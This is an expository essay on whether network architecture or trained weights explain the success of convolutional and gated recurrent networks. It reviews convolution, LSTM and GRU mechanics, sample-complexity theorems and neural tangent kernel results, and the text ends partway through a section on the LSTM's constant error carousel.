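# Architecture versus training in the success of convolutional and recurrent networks

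## What architecture and weights are, and what the claim says

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through layers of simple units. What it computes depends on its architecture and its weights. The architecture is the fixed plan of units, connections and operations. The weights are the numbers on the connections, which are normally set by training. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, have an architecture suited to pictures, in which each unit processes a small patch and the same weights are used at every position. Gated recurrent networks have an architecture suited to sequences such as speech or text. They process one element at a time and carry a memory forward, using special units to control what the memory keeps.

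Few people doubt that this fit helps. Some researchers go further and hold that the structure explains why these networks work more than the training of the weights does. Synced's press article *Are Weights Really Important to Neural Networks?* framed the dispute as nature versus nurture, comparing architecture to the innate brain and weights to what the brain has learned. The claim that structure matters more can mean several different things, and telling them apart requires some technical background.

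### Layers, weights and training

The plainest kind of layer is fully connected: every unit reads every unit of the layer before. Unit $i$ multiplies each input $x_k$ by a weight, adds a constant called a bias, and puts the sum through a fixed nonlinear function $\varphi$:

$$h_i = \varphi\Big(b_i + \sum_k W_{i,k}\,x_k\Big)$$

Two common choices for $\varphi$ are the sigmoid $\sigma$, which squeezes any number into the range 0 to 1, and tanh, which squeezes it into −1 to 1.

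Training usually starts from random weights. The network processes a batch of examples, a loss function $L$ measures how wrong its answers are, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Gradient descent then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, $w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\partial L/\partial w$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. These steps repeat many thousands of times, and the architecture stays the same throughout.

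A small example is LeNet, an early digit-reading network, which the online textbook chapter Dive into Deep Learning's *LeNet* rebuilds in simplified form. Its architecture is a short list of choices: two convolutional layers with 5×5 windows, a pooling step after each, then fully connected layers of 120, 84 and 10 units, with sigmoids in between. Its weights and biases come to 61,706 numbers. After 30 passes through Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, it labels 88 to 90% of new pictures correctly. The learning rate matters a good deal here. At 0.1 the same network had reached only about 73% after ten passes, and the textbook's authors had to raise the rate twentyfold. (Synced's article counts settings of this sort as architecture. They fit better under training, since they govern how the weights change and play no part in the finished network.)

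### Convolution and pooling

A fully connected layer takes an image as a flat list of numbers, so its structure doesn't show which pixels were neighbours. A convolutional layer keeps the grid and restricts the weights in two ways. Each unit connects only to a small neighbourhood of the input (locality), and the units at all positions use the same weights (weight sharing).

Dive into Deep Learning's *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* shows the effect on a signal of eight samples that feeds eight units. Fully connected, the layer has 64 weights. With weight sharing, a weight may depend only on the offset between input and output, and there are 15 offsets, from −7 to 7. If each unit may also look no further than one sample to either side, 3 weights remain. For images the same reasoning gives

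$$H_{n,i,j} = b_n + \sum_{m}\;\sum_{|p|\le d,\;|q|\le d} K_{n,m,p,q}\;X_{m,\,i+p,\,j+q}$$

Here $X$ is the input, $(i,j)$ a position and $m$ an input channel (a colour photograph has three: red, green and blue). $K$ is the kernel, the small block of weights that slides across the image, and $b_n$ is a bias. The offsets $p$ and $q$ run over the window around the position. Each output channel $n$ has its own kernel and so can respond to its own pattern, say a vertical edge. Locality appears in the formula as the limit $d$ on the offsets. Weight sharing appears as an absence: $K$ carries no index for position. (Strictly, this operation is cross-correlation, because a true convolution flips the kernel first. For learned kernels the difference has no effect on what the layer can compute.)

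When the input of such a layer shifts, its output shifts by the same amount. This property is called translation equivariance. The textbook also proves that any linear layer with this property on an unbounded grid must share the same weights across all positions. On real images, the property weakens near the borders.

The savings are large. Take a 32×32 colour image, which is 3,072 numbers, and a layer that produces 16 channels at the same 32×32 positions, which is 16,384 numbers. With padded borders and biases ignored, the counts are:

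| Layer | What each output reads | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all 3,072 inputs, with its own weights | 3,072 × 16,384 = 50,331,648 |
| Locally connected, 3×3 windows | 3×3×3 = 27 inputs, with its own weights | 27 × 16,384 = 442,368 |
| Convolutional, 3×3 windows | 27 inputs, with weights common to all positions | 27 × 16 = 432 |

Locality divides the number of weights by about 114, and weight sharing divides it again by 1,024, the number of positions. If the image were twice as wide and twice as tall, the fully connected layer would need sixteen times as many weights, while the convolutional layer would still need 432.

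The fully connected layer could compute everything the convolutional one does by setting most of its weights to zero and repeating the rest in the right pattern. The convolutional architecture therefore only restricts what the layer can compute. This restriction is an inductive bias, a tendency of a learning system to favour some solutions over others that fit the same data. It helps when useful features are local and mean the same thing wherever they appear, and hurts when they don't. For example, a single convolutional layer can't use absolute position to distinguish an eye near the top of a passport photograph from a similar-looking nostril lower down.

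Pooling usually follows convolution. A pooling layer slides a window of $k \times k$ positions across each channel in steps of $s$ and replaces the contents with one number, either their average or their maximum:

$$P_{n,i,j} = \max_{0 \le p,q < k} H_{n,\;si+p,\;sj+q}$$

Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* uses the example of a 3×3 grid that holds the numbers 0 to 8 in reading order. A 2×2 window moving one step at a time yields the maxima 4, 5, 7 and 8, or the averages 2, 3, 5 and 6. Pooling has no weights to learn, and it provides some tolerance to small movements. With 2×2 blocks that don't overlap, a feature that moves one pixel sideways leaves the output unchanged if it stays inside its block, which happens for half of the starting columns. Otherwise the response moves to the next output cell. Pooling over the whole map discards position, which suits a question like "is there a cat in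 this picture?"

### Recurrence and gates

A recurrent network carries a hidden state $h_t$, a list of numbers that it updates at each step $t$ from the previous state and the new input $x_t$. In its simple form the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}\,h_{t-1} + W_{xh}\,x_t + b)$$

A recurrent network uses the same matrices at every step, so it shares weights across time. Its weights and hidden state both store information, so they are easy to confuse. Dive into Deep Learning's *Long Short-Term Memory (LSTM)* describes the weights as long-term memory, which holds general knowledge and changes slowly during training, and the passing activity of the units as short-term memory. A network with frozen weights can still carry information from the start of a sentence in its hidden state.

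The simple update rewrites the entire state at every step, and early information tends to fade fast. The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, adds a separate memory cell $c_t$ and three gates. A gate is a unit whose output, between 0 and 1, multiplies a signal and so controls how much of it passes. In the common form that Dive into Deep Learning's *Gated Recurrent Networks* sets out, the equations are

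$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_{xi}x_t + W_{hi}h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_{xf}x_t + W_{hf}h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_{xo}x_t + W_{ho}h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
\tilde c_t &= \tanh(W_{xc}x_t + W_{hc}h_{t-1} + b_c) && \text{candidate content}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde c_t && \text{memory cell}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
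\end{aligned}
$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory the cell keeps. The input gate sets how much of the new candidate goes in. The output gate sets how much of the cell the rest of the network gets to see. Suppose one cell holds 0.8, the forget gate is at 0.95, the input gate at 0.1, the candidate is −0.5 and the output gate is at 0.2. The cell moves to 0.95 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.71, while the hidden state shows only 0.12. The memory is nearly intact and mostly out of sight until a later step opens the output gate.

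The gated recurrent unit (GRU) merges the cell state and hidden state into one vector and updates it by $h_t = z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1-z_t)\odot \tilde h_t$, where the update gate $z_t$ sets the mix of old state and new candidate. The candidate is $\tilde h_t = \tanh(W_{xh}x_t + W_{hh}(r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$, where the reset gate $r_t$ sets how much of the old state enters the candidate.

Gates ease learning because a stored value, and the training signal that travels back along the same path, can cross many steps almost undiminished. The equations allow this but don't guarantee it. With the forget gate at 0.999 and no new input, a stored value takes 693 steps to fall by half. If all biases start at zero, as they often do, the gates begin near 0.5 and the value roughly halves at every step. So although the architecture enables an LSTM to remember, how long it remembers depends partly on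 its weights.

### Where the designs came from

The convolutional design began with experiments on cats and monkeys, in which the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges and bars within small patches of the visual field. Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutional Neural Networks* calls this finding an inspiration for the design rather than a blueprint. Fukushima (1980), in *Neocognitron*, built a network on Hubel and Wiesel's model of the cortex. Its "S-cells" detect features, and its "C-cells" respond whenever at least one S-cell in a small neighbourhood does, which is essentially pooling. The S-cells form planes, and all cells in a plane have the same input connections, shifted in position.

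The neocognitron learned without labels. For each pattern, the procedure selected strongly responding S-cells, strengthened their connections, and strengthened those of every other cell in the same plane by the same amount. The connections into the C-cells never changed. Fukushima conceded that nobody knew whether real synapses change together in this way.

Nine years later LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, trained a network of this family with backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes. They described its architecture as "highly constrained and specifically designed for the task". They aimed to minimise the free parameters the learning algorithm had to determine, without reducing the network's computing power too much, because fewer free parameters make correct generalisation more likely. *Backpropagation Applied to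 Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) likewise argues that building constraints from the task into a network's architecture can greatly improve how well it generalises.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2016) write in *LSTM* that the original had input and output gates but no forget gate, which Felix Gers and colleagues added later so that the network could reset its state. Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) introduced the GRU for machine translation in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*. They wanted something simpler than the LSTM, and reported that an ordinary tanh unit without gates gave no meaningful result in preliminary experiments.

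All of these designers trained their networks. They saw structure as a way to make learning work. This view is much weaker than the claim that structure matters more than learning.

### Three readings of the claim

"The architecture explains the success" can mean at least the following:

- (a) The structure already computes something useful before any training.
- (b) Under equal training, the structure decides how much data and computation a network needs.
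- (c) The structure suffices, and trained weights add little.

Reading (a) is the easiest to test, by giving the network random weights, leaving them untrained, and checking whether its activity is useful. *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (Gaier and Ha, 2019) cites earlier work in which convolutional networks with random starting weights helped to sharpen and repair images, and a random LSTM with a trained output layer predicted time series. An untrained convolutional network should beat both the raw input and an untrained network without the convolutional structure. Otherwise, something else explains the result, perhaps just having many random features.

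Reading (b) assumes that the networks are trained. Evidence for it comes from proofs about sample complexity (the number of examples needed to reach a given accuracy) and from experiments that train different architectures on the same data with the same budget. A good experiment also breaks the match between structure and data to see whether the advantage disappears. The LeNet chapter of Dive into Deep Learning does this with Fashion-MNIST by applying one fixed scrambling to the 784 pixels of every picture. A fully connected network stays at about 87% accuracy because the scrambling only reorders its first-layer weights. The chapter reports that LeNet, retrained on the scrambled pictures, fell from about 90% to between 85% and 86%, at or slightly below the fully connected network. The scrambling removed the pixel neighbourhoods but kept the information in the pictures, and the training was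 unchanged. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of the architecture well, though the effect is small, since LeNet's original lead was only one to three percentage points.

Reading (c) is much the strongest. Supporting it would require an untrained network to perform nearly as well as a trained network of the same architecture, on a task hard enough for training to make a difference. Performance above chance is not enough, and (a) can be true while (c) is false. Gaier and Ha draw a similar line when they discuss ordinary architecture search, which looks for designs that perform well once trained. They write that nobody supposes those designs solve the task untrained: "The weights *are* the solution". They instead looked for wiring that works without weight training, which puts their project closer to (c) than most of the literature.

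A network computes nothing until its weights have values, so every experiment that tests architecture alone needs a rule for setting them, and the rule can matter. Gaier and Ha found that their networks could work when all connections shared one weight, but failed when each connection had its own random weight.

In experiments, "untrained" networks often end in a trained linear readout, a simple layer that turns the network's activity into an answer. This layer can account for much of the score. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a linear classifier working directly from the pixels already reaches 91.6% accuracy, according to a figure Gaier and Ha cite. If a random network with a trained readout reached 92%, that would be almost no evidence about the effect of the network's structure.

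Sometimes training sets far more than the readout. The two convolutional layers of the textbook LeNet hold 4% of its parameters, so an experimenter could freeze both at random values and still train the other 96%. In *Rethinking the Role of Spatial Mixing* (2025), the spatial filters, which combine neighbouring positions, are random, but the weights that combine channels are trained. These networks classify images nearly as well as fully trained ones. This result is about spatial filters and doesn't show how well the same networks would do with nothing trained.

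The other complication is that designing an architecture can build in knowledge of the task. LeCun and colleagues wrote that "some effort must be devoted to designing appropriate constraints into the architecture", and that effort drew on what people knew about images and digits. When a program does the designing, the dependence on data is even clearer. Gaier and Ha's search ranks candidate networks partly by their scores on the task itself. The search doesn't train any weights, but the wiring it produces contains information about the task that would otherwise have had to come through training.

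## Mathematical results on convolution: how structure reduces the data needed

Scrambling the pixels of Fashion-MNIST lowered LeNet's accuracy by a few points, but that result covers only one network and one dataset. A proof can show how fast a convolutional network's advantage grows with the size of the input, as long as the task is simple enough to analyse. Theorists often create such tasks with the teacher-student method. One network, the teacher, has fixed weights and labels random inputs. A second network, the student, trains on those labelled inputs. Because the theorists know the teacher's weights, they can calculate the student's remaining error after any number of examples, and they can change one property of the student at a time.

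Theorists also choose the teacher. If the teacher is itself convolutional, a convolutional student starts with the right assumption, which should help. The proofs show how much it helps, and whether the help comes from locality or from weight sharing. Nearly all of them concern students that learn (a theorem by Andrew Saxe and colleagues about the frequencies that random filters pick out is an exception), so they are evidence for reading (b), that structure decides how much data a network needs, but can't establish reading (c), that trained weights add little.

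### A task that is hard for fully connected networks

A fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one, so a proof that considers only what the two can compute will never find a gap. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, got around this by bringing the training algorithm into the proof. Their task draws $2d$ independent numbers from a standard normal distribution and asks whether the first half has the larger sum of squares:

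$$y = \mathrm{sign}\big(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert v\rVert^2\big)$$

Here $u$ and $v$ are the two halves of the input, and $\lVert u\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares in $u$. On a colour image, a similar question would be whether the red channel is stronger overall than the green one. A fully connected network that starts from Gaussian random weights and trains by ordinary gradient descent needs on the order of $d^2$ examples to learn this, however deep or wide it is. The argument rests on a symmetry:

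1. Rotate every input by the same orthogonal matrix $U$. The first layer used to compute $Wx$. If its weights now start at $WU^\top$, it computes $WU^\top Ux = Wx$, and all later layers receive the same numbers as before.
2. Gradient descent preserves this relation. The gradient for the rotated weights is the old gradient times $U^\top$, so after each step the new weights are still the old ones times $U^\top$.
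3. Gaussian starting weights have no preferred direction, so $WU^\top$ is exactly as likely a start as $W$. On average, then, the network learns the rotated task as well as the original.
4. It follows that a network which learns the task from $n$ examples also learns every rotated version of it from $n$ examples. The Gaussian inputs look the same after rotation, so only the labels carry information about which version is the true one.
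5. There are a great many versions. A 45-degree rotation turns $a^2-b^2$ into $2ab$, and the rotated tasks include every rule of the form $\mathrm{sign}(u^\top V v)$, where $V$ is any $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix. It takes $d(d-1)/2$ independent numbers to specify $V$.
6. One label carries at most one bit. Singling out the right version therefore takes a number of labels proportional to $d^2$.

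For an input the size of a 32×32 colour image, $d$ is 1,536 and $V$ has about 1.18 million free numbers.

Step 1 fails for a convolutional network, because $WU^\top$ generally loses the repeated pattern that weight sharing requires. Li and colleagues show that a two-layer convolutional network can learn the task from a number of examples that doesn't depend on $d$, even when gradient descent trains only the second layer. This works because the fixed part of the network can square the inputs and pool each half. The architecture therefore supplies most of the solution, which leaves only a few numbers to learn.

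The same paper illustrates this handicap with a smaller example. Each input has one nonzero entry, either +1 or −1, in one of $d$ positions, and the label is its sign. A learner with the rotation symmetry can use only the inner products between a new input and the training inputs. Suppose $d$ is 1,000 and the learner is trained on 499 examples. For more than half of new inputs, the nonzero entry is in a position that was zero in every training example. All the inner products are then zero and the learner can only guess, so it is wrong at least a quarter of the time. A model with a single weight shared by all 1,000 positions would classify every input correctly after one example.

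The result depends on the training method. Adam and AdaGrad, two popular variants of gradient descent, rescale the step for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. They preserve only the symmetry under reordering of the inputs, which is why scrambling the pixels made no difference to the fully connected network. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for these methods, on the task of telling two adjacent bright pixels from two bright pixels with a dark one between them. The fully connected network needs at least $d/10$ examples, while the number the convolutional network needs is again independent of $d$.

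They also ran the sum-of-squares comparison with real networks. Convolutional networks with 10 hidden channels consistently beat fully connected ones with thousands of units per layer. A sizeable gap remained when the inputs were photographs from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes, although the labels still came from the artificial rule.

### Locality and weight sharing taken apart

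Going from a fully connected to a convolutional network adds both locality and weight sharing. Separating their effects requires a middle case, the locally connected network, which has locality but not weight sharing. Wang and Wu (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Inductive Biases in Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared the symmetries of the three learning procedures to prove that the data needed differs between fully and locally connected networks, and between locally connected and convolutional ones. Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024), in *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, objected that the tasks in both earlier proofs bear little resemblance to vision. The labels in those tasks depended on sums of squares across the whole input, whereas a cat is a local pattern that may appear anywhere against an irrelevant background.

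Their own task has $k$ patches of $d$ numbers each. One patch, chosen at random, holds a fixed pattern or its negative, and the label is the pattern's sign. Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ is added to the whole input. All three students have one hidden layer of $k$ units with a soft threshold, which sets weak responses to zero. The table gives the bounds, with an example for a 32×32 colour image cut into 64 patches of 4×4 pixels ($k=64$, $d=48$). The example sets $\sigma^2=1$ and ignores constant and logarithmic factors, so its numbers show proportions, not sample counts.

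| Student | Examples needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | at least $\sigma^2k^2d$ | 196,608 |
| Locally connected | at least $\sigma^2kd$, at most $\sigma^2k(k+d)$ | 3,072 to 7,168 |
| Convolutional | at most $\sigma^2(k+d)$ | 112 |

The first factor of $k$ arises because only about $m/k$ of $m$ examples show the pattern at any given position. The locally connected network has to learn the pattern separately at each position, which takes about $\sigma^2 d$ examples with the pattern there, or $\sigma^2 kd$ in total. The fully connected network also has to learn each position separately, but its architecture doesn't specify which $d$ of the $kd$ inputs belong together. It therefore has to find a direction in $kd$ dimensions at each position, which raises the total by another factor of $k$, to $\sigma^2k^2d$. The convolutional network uses all its examples to train one filter,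 and in the proof it needs only two gradient steps. The first step gives the filter a weak resemblance to the pattern. The threshold then suppresses most of the patches that contain only noise, so the second step works from a cleaner signal.

By this reasoning, locality and weight sharing should each reduce the data needed by a factor of 64 in the example. The proven bounds guarantee a factor of only about 27 for each, because the upper bounds contain $k+d$ instead of the expected $d$. Lahoti and colleagues think the extra $k$ comes from how they analyse gradient descent, but that gradient descent may also really need the additional data.

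### Locality and the learning curve

If test error falls with the number of examples $n$ as $n^{-\beta}$, an architecture can reduce the data needed by a fixed factor, which leaves $\beta$ unchanged, or it can increase $\beta$, which makes the error fall faster as $n$ grows. Favero, Cagnetta and Wyart (2021), in *Locality defeats the curse of dimensionality in convolutional teacher-student scenarios*, asked which part of convolution affects $\beta$.

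Their students use kernel regression. A kernel is a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs, and the prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training examples. The locally connected kernel compares patches at matching positions only. The convolutional kernel compares every patch of one input with every patch of the other, so a pattern counts as similar wherever it occurs. The teacher is a sum of random functions, each of which reads a patch of $t$ numbers. For a student with filters of size $s \ge t$, and as long as the teacher is not too smooth relative to the student's kernel, they find

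$$\beta = \frac{\alpha_t}{s}$$

where $\alpha_t$ measures how smooth the teacher's functions are. The total input size $d$ doesn't appear. It returns only when the filter covers the whole input, so that $s=d$.

When $\alpha_t=1$ and each input has nine numbers, error falls as $n^{-1/3}$ with filters of size 3, so halving the error takes 8 times as many examples. With filters that cover all nine numbers, halving it takes 512 times as many. Weight sharing does not change the exponent, but to reach any given error, the locally connected student needs more examples than the convolutional one by a factor equal to the number of patches (nine here, if they overlap).

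Favero and colleagues conclude that locality is the main source of convolution's performance. That is right for the exponent, but the fixed factor can be very large. For a 32×32 image with a patch around every pixel, the factor is 1,024, which would raise the number of training images needed from 50,000 to 51 million.

Favero and colleagues derive $\beta$ with a non-rigorous method from statistical physics, but they also prove a similar result under an extra assumption, and their simulations agree closely with the formula. On CIFAR-10, error also fell faster with smaller filters. But if the student's filter is smaller than the teacher's, error eventually stops falling, however much data is added.

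### Exact learning curves, with and without correlation

A kernel student never changes its features, and the other bounds leave out constants. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, avoid both limitations with a model whose entire training they can calculate. The input has $P$ positions with $D$ numbers at each, like a deep layer with many channels. The teacher applies one kernel, which spans $k_t$ neighbouring positions, at every position (wrapping around at the ends), passes each result through an S-shaped function and sums the outputs. The convolutional student has the same form, but its kernel spans $k_s$ positions. The locally connected student uses the same windows as the convolutional student, with a separate kernel for each of the $P$ positions. Both students take one gradient step on each example and never reuse it.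 When $D$ is large, random fluctuations average out, and a few summary quantities, such as the overlap between student and teacher weights, obey exact differential equations. Simulations at $D=1{,}000$ match these equations.

Suppose $P=4$, $k_s=3$ and $D=1{,}000$. The convolutional student has 3,000 weights and the locally connected one has 12,000. If the positions are uncorrelated and the learning rates equal, the locally connected student follows the same error curve exactly four times more slowly, so it needs 20,000 examples to reach an error that the convolutional student reaches after 5,000. This is because each example contributes to a shared kernel's gradient from all four positions, but to a separate kernel's gradient from only one.

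Locality has a milder effect in this model. A convolutional student with $k_s=k_t$ learns the teacher from a number of examples proportional to $D$, while one with a larger kernel needs on the order of $D \log D$. Mori and Weber found this by solving the equations numerically and have not proved it. A kernel that is too wide can hold the teacher's kernel at several shifted positions, and at first it overlaps with all of them about equally. Training then reaches a plateau that is symmetric under reflection of the kernel. The student can leave it only because its random starting weights are slightly asymmetric, by an amount of order $1/\sqrt{D}$. This asymmetry grows exponentially, so the plateau's length, counted in examples per feature, is proportional to $\log D$. Raising $D$ from a thousand to a trillion would make the plateau only about four times as long.

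This penalty is much smaller than the one Favero and colleagues found, at least partly because the set-ups differ. Here the number of positions stays fixed while $D$ grows, so an oversized kernel multiplies the number of weights by a modest constant. In Favero and colleagues' set-up, the kernel students had to fit an unknown function of every number in the window.

Neighbouring parts of a photograph resemble each other, so Mori and Weber also let every pair of positions have correlation $c$. They add random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the labels. With a small constant learning rate $\eta$, each student that has found the teacher's solution settles at a residual error, which to leading order is

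$$\varepsilon_{\text{local}} = \frac{P\,\eta\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2T}}, \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{conv}} = \varepsilon_{\text{local}} + \frac{c\,P(P-1)\,\eta\sigma^2}{\pi\sqrt{(1+T-Tc)(1+T+Tc)}}$$

where $T$ is the average squared size of the teacher's weights. Take $P=4$, $T=1$ and $c=0.5$. In units of $\eta\sigma^2$, the locally connected student's error is $4/(\pi\sqrt{3}) \approx 0.735$, and the convolutional student has an extra $6/(\pi\sqrt{3.75}) \approx 0.986$. That gives the last row of this table, and the paper's formulas for random starting weights give the other values for $c=0.5$:

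| $P=4$, $T=1$ | Convolutional | Locally connected |
|---|---|---|
| Error before training, $c=0$ | 2.67 | 2.67 |
| Error before training, $c=0.5$ | 6.53 | 4.60 |
| Residual error, $c=0$ | $0.74\,\eta\sigma^2$ | $0.74\,\eta\sigma^2$ |
| Residual error, $c=0.5$ | $1.72\,\eta\sigma^2$ | $0.74\,\eta\sigma^2$ |

When positions are correlated, the shared kernel's errors are similar at every position and add up, while the errors of four separate kernels are independent and partly cancel. In a run with $c=0.5$, no label noise and equal learning rates, the locally connected student also converged faster, even though it had four times as many weights.

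Comparing the students at equal learning rates is not quite fair, however. Residual error is proportional to $\eta$, so the convolutional student can make up the difference in the last row by taking steps 2.3 times smaller. When Mori and Weber gave each student the best constant learning rate for a given length of training, the locally connected one did better in short runs and the convolutional one did better in long runs. The crossover came later when the correlation was stronger. The better architecture therefore depends on the learning rate and the length of training, even though the teacher is convolutional.

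It is unclear how far this applies to photographs. Correlations between their pixels fade with distance, and they contain edges and objects, which Gaussian inputs lack. Mori and Weber point out that fully connected networks can learn localized filters when inputs are not Gaussian.

### Shifted copies in place of shared weights

A designer who knows that shifts don't affect the answer can also put this knowledge into the data by training an unconstrained network on shifted copies of each example, which is called data augmentation. Waber, Piccolo and colleagues (2026) compared data augmentation directly with weight sharing in *Symmetry-Aware Feature Learning*. Their teacher sums the responses of one filter in $r$ shifted positions. The filter spans all $d$ inputs, so the comparison doesn't involve locality.

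They measured how many fresh examples a student needs before one of its filters clearly resembles one of the teacher's. For a class of polynomial teachers, and up to logarithmic factors, the student needs $d^{p-1}$ examples with weight sharing and $r\,d^{p-1}$ without it. Here $p \ge 3$ is larger when the teacher's nonlinearity leaves a weaker signal early in training. With $r = 50$ shifts, a student with unshared weights needs about 50 times as many examples. If it trains on all 50 shifted copies of each example, it needs only $d^{p-1}$ fresh examples, as with weight sharing.

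Augmentation leaves the average gradient unchanged but reduces the noise around it, which allows a learning rate $r$ times larger. It also requires more computation, since each example now needs gradients for $r$ inputs. So in this model, a good training set can reproduce any statistical advantage of weight sharing. This supports the view that stresses data and training, although someone still has to know which shifts to apply. The result also covers only the weight-sharing half of convolution, because shifted copies don't provide the information that useful features are small.

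### Convolutional kernels on real images

All of these teachers are artificial. Kernels offer a way to test convolutional structure on photographs without letting the network learn features. The wider a network is, the less training changes each of its weights in proportion, and in the limit of infinite width its internal features stay as the random start left them. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net*, proved for fully connected networks that a wide enough trained network makes almost the same predictions as regression with the neural tangent kernel:

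$$K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left\langle \frac{\partial f(\theta,x)}{\partial\theta},\; \frac{\partial f(\theta,x')}{\partial\theta}\right\rangle$$

Two inputs count as similar if the same small changes to the weights $\theta$ would change the output $f$ in the same way for both. The kernel averages this similarity over random starting weights, so it depends on the architecture and the rule for drawing those weights, but not on the training data. The labels are used afterwards, when solving a system of linear equations gives each training image one coefficient per class. With 50,000 images and ten classes, the readout is very large, with 500,000 fitted numbers.

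Arora and colleagues worked out how to compute the convolutional version exactly and compared it on CIFAR-10 with ordinary trained networks of the same design. Neither side used data augmentation or other common aids. These are the test accuracies, with and without a final pooling step that averages over all positions:

| Layers | Trained, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Trained, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
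|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0% | 64.5% | 63.8% | 70.5% |
| 6 | 64.1% | 66.0% | 83.8% | 76.7% |
| 11 | 69.5% | 65.9% | 82.9% | 77.4% |
| 21 | 75.6% | 64.1% | 83.3% | 77.1% |

The best kernel comes within about six points of the best trained network, so fixed convolutional features can achieve much of the accuracy of trained ones on this dataset. The kernels are more accurate at three layers, but without pooling the trained networks keep improving up to 21 layers, while the kernels level off at about 66%.

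Pooling also lets weight sharing affect a kernel. Without pooling, the last step of the calculation compares the two images only at matching positions, as in Favero and colleagues' locally connected kernel. At 11 layers, pooling adds 11.5 points of accuracy. Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, likewise found that the shift symmetry of convolutional layers helps only in fairly narrow networks, which don't behave like kernels.

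Fully connected networks show the opposite pattern. In Lee and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, fully connected kernels beat trained fully connected networks, even after the researchers tuned the learning rate, penalised large weights and stopped training early. The trained networks caught up only when the researchers averaged the predictions of several. But averaging several trained convolutional networks with pooling gave clearly better results than any kernel. Learning features thus helped the convolutional design much more than the fully connected one, which makes it hard to treat the effects of structure and training as separate contributions that add up.

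Later kernels were more accurate. *Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* reached 89% in 2019, about the accuracy of AlexNet, the trained convolutional network from 2012. Its best kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns. It also used mirrored copies of the images, a pooling step with an effect similar to shifting the images slightly, and a first layer made of random patches cut from images, so its features did depend partly on the data. *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (Adlam, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reached 91.2%, then the record for a pure kernel method, by using augmentation to enlarge the training set 20-fold.

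Even with fixed features, accuracy depends heavily on the amount of data. When Arora and colleagues trained their 11-layer pooling kernel on only 2,000 images, its accuracy fell from 77.4% to 51.9%.

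## Mathematical results on recurrence: what gates do for memory and learning

The central result about recurrent networks concerns whether an error at the end of a sequence can change how the network treats the beginning. This problem is more basic than how many examples a network needs to learn, which is the subject of most theorems about convolution. According to *Recurrent neural networks* (2024), the wish to overcome it has driven most of the development of recurrent architectures.

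### How the training signal fades

Take the simple recurrent network $h_t = \tanh(W_{hh}h_{t-1} + W_{xh}x_t + b)$ and suppose its loss $L$ depends on the state at the last step $T$. To work out how an earlier state $h_k$ affected the loss, backpropagation multiplies one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\,J_T\,J_{T-1}\cdots J_{k+1}, \qquad J_t = \mathrm{diag}(1-h_t^2)\,W_{hh}$$

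The matrix $J_t$ gives the effect of a small change in one state on the next, and $1-h_t^2$, the slope of tanh, never exceeds 1. Because the network uses the same weights at every step, the gradient for those weights is a sum of contributions from all steps. Contributions from the distant past contain the longest products of these matrices.

With a single unit, each factor is a single number. If that number is 0.9, about 0.00003 of the signal survives 100 steps, so the last step contributes about 38,000 times as much to the gradient as a step 100 places earlier, other things being equal. If it is 1.1, the signal grows almost 14,000-fold over the same 100 steps. A higher learning rate doesn't help with fading because it leaves the ratio between distant and recent contributions unchanged, as *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) explains.

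*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) shows that, for any nonlinear function whose steepest slope is $\gamma$, the signal must vanish whenever $W_{hh}$ stretches every vector by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$. That limit is 1 for tanh and 4 for the sigmoid. To handle exploding gradients without changing the architecture, the paper proposes shrinking the gradient to a fixed size whenever it exceeds a threshold.

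Larger weights do not necessarily prevent gradients from vanishing. A single tanh unit with a self-connection of 2 and no input settles at either 0.96 or −0.96 and stays there, so it can store one bit indefinitely. But the slope of tanh at those values is only 0.083, so each step backward multiplies the gradient by about 0.17, and after 100 steps it has shrunk by a factor of about $10^{78}$. The stability that protects the bit also wipes out the effect of small changes to earlier states, which gradient descent relies on to learn what to store.

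### The constant error carousel

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber asked what a unit with a connection to itself would need in order to pass the signal back unchanged. The slope times the self-weight must equal 1 for every input, which forces the unit to be linear. They set the self-weight to 1 and called the result the constant error carousel. In the original LSTM, the memory cell is such a unit, and new content is simply added to it:

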